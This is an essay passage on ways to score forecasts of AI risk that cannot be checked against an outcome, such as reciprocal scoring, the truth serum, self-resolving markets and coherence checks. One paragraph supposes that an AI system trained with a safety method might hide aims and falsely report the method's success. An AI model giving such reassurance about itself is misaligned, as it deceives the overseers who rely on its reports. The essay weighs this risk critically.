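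The tournament's short-run results also give reason to doubt that skill at predicting others is a good sign of general accuracy. If it were, we might expect the most accurate forecasters to be less worried too, but the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no link between accuracy and worry.

A later tournament would have another difficulty, because anyone can now look up the 2022 medians. A forecaster who has to predict what superforecasters will say about extinction could just copy the 2022 figure of 0.38%. In a footnote to their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues warned more generally that the method fails unless organizers prevent "lazy shortcuts", and that neither team can be allowed to know the other's starting opinions.

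Their 2021 paper suggests that organizers keep team membership secret, use more than two teams, and have outside judges grade the participants' reasoning. These precautions should catch people who do no work. But a hardworking forecaster who follows every rule may sensibly conclude that opinions about AI risk change slowly and that the old median is still the best prediction. Organizers would then get back the median they had already published.

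### Answers that are more common than predicted

Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to hide an unusual opinion. Peer prediction, which economists proposed in 2005, is meant to avoid this by treating each person's answer as evidence about what another person will answer. If one reviewer likes a paper, the next reviewer is more likely to like it too, even if most reviewers reject most papers. But the organizer has to know how likely each answer was to begin with to calculate the right payments.

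Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, gets this information from the participants. Each person gives her own answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer earns

ln(actual share / average predicted share)

so people do well if their answer is more common than the group predicted. Prelec uses a geometric average, and also rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.

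Suppose an organizer asks a large group of researchers whether D would end AI risk. If D would, 40% of them will find convincing evidence that it would. If D wouldn't, 10% will find evidence that it would, and that evidence will look just as convincing. All the researchers know these figures and start out thinking D is equally likely to work or fail.

A researcher who finds such evidence raises her probability that D works to 80% and predicts that 34% of the group will answer yes. One who finds none lowers hers to 40% and predicts 22%. If everybody answers honestly, the results are as follows.

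| | D works | D doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Share who answer yes | 40% | 10% |
| Average predicted share of yes | 26% | 23% |
| Score for answering yes | 0.42 | −0.83 |
| Score for answering no | −0.20 | 0.16 |

A researcher with favourable evidence expects to score 0.17 for answering yes and −0.12 for answering no. A researcher without it expects −0.33 for yes and 0.02 for no. Each therefore expects to score highest by answering honestly, provided the others do too.

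Most researchers answer "no" whether or not D works, so a majority vote would always reject it. But "yes" is more common than predicted only if D works. Someone who knew nothing about AI could therefore tell whether D works by comparing the answers with the predictions.

This works because the researchers agree on the 40% and the 10%. Nobody has seen a world where a real remedy ended AI risk, so nobody has been able to count how many researchers found it convincing there. B might say that researchers find convincing evidence for every fashionable idea. If yes answers were unexpectedly common, that might only mean that D had more admirers than people had realized.

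Lehmann reports that real participants often start with very different opinions, and that they can earn as much or more by coordinating on a false answer. In a 2014 experiment on peer prediction, online workers who played a simple game repeatedly soon learned to coordinate in this way. A group paid a flat fee was more honest. But the game favoured the flat fee, because cheating was unusually easy and honest answers took no effort.

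In most experiments on the truth serum, experimenters told people that honest answers would earn the most, but didn't test the formula itself. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, and it seems to work. In one experiment, people who didn't have to pay said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while people who did have to pay gave 44%. A third group, told that honesty would earn the most, said 47%.

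A method like this could help a regulator find out what a company's employees privately think of its safety measures, which would be valuable if they were hiding doubts. But if they sincerely believed in a measure that didn't work, the regulator would get honest answers that were wrong.

### Letting the last forecaster stand in for the outcome

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market where the final forecast replaces the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, and each sees all the earlier forecasts before making her own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. If that chance is 2%, the market lasts 50 forecasts on average.

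The organizer pays a forecaster for improving on the one before her. If the previous forecast was p, hers is q and the final one is r, she gets

r ln(q / p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Suppose the market is about the risk that would remain after D, and she moves the forecast from 20% to 5%. If the final forecast is 4%, she gains 0.11, and if it is back at 20%, she loses 0.14. Someone who only repeats the previous forecast gets nothing, so if everyone in a market copied one another, they would all get nothing.

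Most forecasters are scored against the last one, because scoring them against the next one, though simpler, would let them gain by misleading that person. By the end of a long market, the last forecaster has seen so much other information that one misleading forecast should hardly affect him. The last few people are too close to the end for this to work, so they get a flat fee.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is in each forecaster's interest if the others are honest. They assume that the forecasters are rational and start from the same opinion, and that their private clues are independent of one another once the truth is fixed.

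Independence makes the last forecaster a good substitute for the truth. Suppose each of a hundred people has her own clue, which points the right way 60% of the time. Typically, 60 clues will point the right way and 40 the wrong way, which gives the last forecaster odds of over 3,000 to 1 in favour of the truth. But if the hundred people share only five clues, typically three right and two wrong, the odds are 1.5 to 1.

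People who forecast AI risk read many of the same papers and argue with many of the same colleagues, so they are probably closer to the second case. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that ordinary prediction markets need much the same assumptions to guarantee honesty, but in those markets the outcome eventually exposes a mistake that everybody shares.

They also note that tests of related methods have been limited, with mixed results. In his May 2025 review of more than 25 such methods, Lehmann concludes that nobody can yet recommend them for science, policy or business. The evidence is weak, partly because most of the methods are too complicated for participants to understand.

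### Can a judge rule on her own safety?

Forecasters could also agree today that a council of experts in 2060 will decide how much risk remained after D, and that its figure will replace the outcome in their Brier scores. A forecaster would then do best by reporting the figure she expects on average. If she trusts the council to be honest and better informed than she is, that average is her own probability. If she expected new evidence to move her probability in a particular direction, she would have moved it already.

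A council of survivors would also largely remove the incentive to report zero risk, which exists because only survivors get scores. Suppose a forecaster thinks A and C are equally likely to be right about D. She puts the remaining risk at about 10%, halfway between A's 0.1% and C's 20%. If the council worked out which of the two was right and scored her against that person's figure, her best report would be 9%, slightly below 10% because the council is a little more likely to exist if A is right.

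The council's instructions would need to specify whether it should rule on how dangerous the world really was or on what was reasonable to believe in 2026. A careful forecaster might do well on one and badly on the other. The second ruling is harder, because people who know how something turned out tend to exaggerate how predictable it was.

Instead of a council, people could ask a future AI system, which might read everything written about D and reconstruct the evidence better than any human expert. But suppose D is a training method and developers used it to train this system. The system will honestly report success if D worked, but it also has a strong reason to report success if D gave it hidden aims. If the chance of a false reassurance after a failure is 90%, a favourable verdict would support success over failure by only 1.11 to 1. An admission of failure would be much more informative.

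Forecasters would know this in advance. Even C would have reason to predict that D leaves almost no risk, since she would expect a reassuring verdict whether she was right or wrong.

People could reduce the problem by asking a system that developers trained without D, or several systems from competing companies. Better still, they could ask for evidence they can check themselves, such as a mathematical proof or an experiment they can repeat. The conflict of interest is also less direct if D is a treaty, although an AI system might have its own reasons to dislike a treaty that limits AI. Human judges can have a conflict of interest too. For example, a minister who spent $100 billion on D will be reluctant to find that it did nothing.

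### Numbers that have to fit together

A coherence check needs no judge, because it compares a forecaster's probabilities only with each other. Suppose she puts the overall risk at 20%, the chance of D at 50% and the risk with D at 1%. She has then committed herself to a figure for the risk without D:

P(X | not D) = (P(X) − P(D) × P(X | D)) / (1 − P(D))

Her other estimates imply that the risk without D is (0.20 − 0.005) / 0.5, or 39%. If she says it is 25%, at least one of her estimates is wrong, and we can tell her so today.

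| Overall risk | Chance of D | Risk with D | Implied risk without D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 1% | 39% |
| 20% | 2% | 1% | 20.4% |
| 5% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 90% | 1% | 191% |

The third forecaster may think of D as a remedy, but her numbers imply that it causes all the danger. The fourth forecaster's numbers are impossible, because if D would practically end the risk, the overall risk can't be much higher than the chance that D doesn't happen. Someone who is 90% sure that researchers will solve alignment, and who thinks this would end the danger, can't also put the danger at 20%.

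The same check works on several remedies at once. Suppose someone names five independent developments, gives each a 30% chance of happening and says that any one of them would end the risk. The chance that none of them happens is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so to be consistent, her estimate of the overall risk can't be higher than that.

Researchers have automated such checks for AI forecasters. In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr found that GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sporting record would get worse over time, which is impossible. Paleka and other colleagues later measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a forecaster at her stated probabilities. For example, if she gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning the same American presidential election, the trader can bet against both and profit whoever wins. Paleka's team found that more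 consistent language models tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved.

Consistency is therefore some evidence of quality, and it can be checked immediately. But the evidence linking consistency to quality comes from questions that resolved soon, and a model could be consistent about AI risk without being right about it. A, B and C would all pass a consistency check, and B would pass most easily because she gives 0.1% whether or not D happens.

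### Long lists of hopes and dangers

Careful people can break these rules without noticing, because they often judge an event more probable when its parts are described. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that students put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58% on average. When other students separately judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average estimates for the three added up to 73%. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. A specific cause brings to mind examples that people overlook when they think about the whole category.

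Yudkowsky's warning about his Manifold market concerns the same effect. A reader who finds each of his fifteen options slightly plausible could give each a 4% chance, which adds up to a 60% chance of a good outcome if no two can happen together. The same reader might have said 10% if asked directly how likely a good outcome was. To match that answer, she would have to give the options an average of 0.7% each, and few people can feel the difference between 0.7% and 4%.

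In the market itself, the prices have to add up to 100%, so the list can't inflate the total, but it can still draw money away from the catch-all and towards the vividly described options.

Splitting a danger into steps that must all happen can have the opposite effect and make the estimate too low. Hadshar quotes Carlsmith's estimate for four steps towards AI systems that seek power and do enormous damage by 2070. Carlsmith gives the steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and these multiply to about 14%. If each figure were ten percentage points higher, the result would be about 25%. A person who is slightly too doubtful at every step can end up with an estimate that is far too low, even if she multiplies correctly.

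Comparing the two kinds of breakdown can help catch errors. Someone who gets a 60% chance of safety from a list of hopes and a 14% chance of disaster from a chain of steps should ask what happens in the other 26% of futures. If she can't say, at least one of her totals is probably wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which.

### Six megatons

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons. They all assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the bomb's fuel, would contribute almost nothing.

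If the designers had been split into two teams and each team paid for predicting the other's estimate, both would have said about 6 megatons and collected the full prize. Their probabilities could also have passed every coherence check, for example by giving a small chance to a yield above 8 megatons and a smaller chance to one above 10. A last forecaster who had read all their calculations would have found the same assumption in each.

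The designers discovered their mistake by setting off the bomb. The lithium-7 did react, and the explosion reached 15 megatons. Its fallout made people ill on islands and on a Japanese fishing boat.
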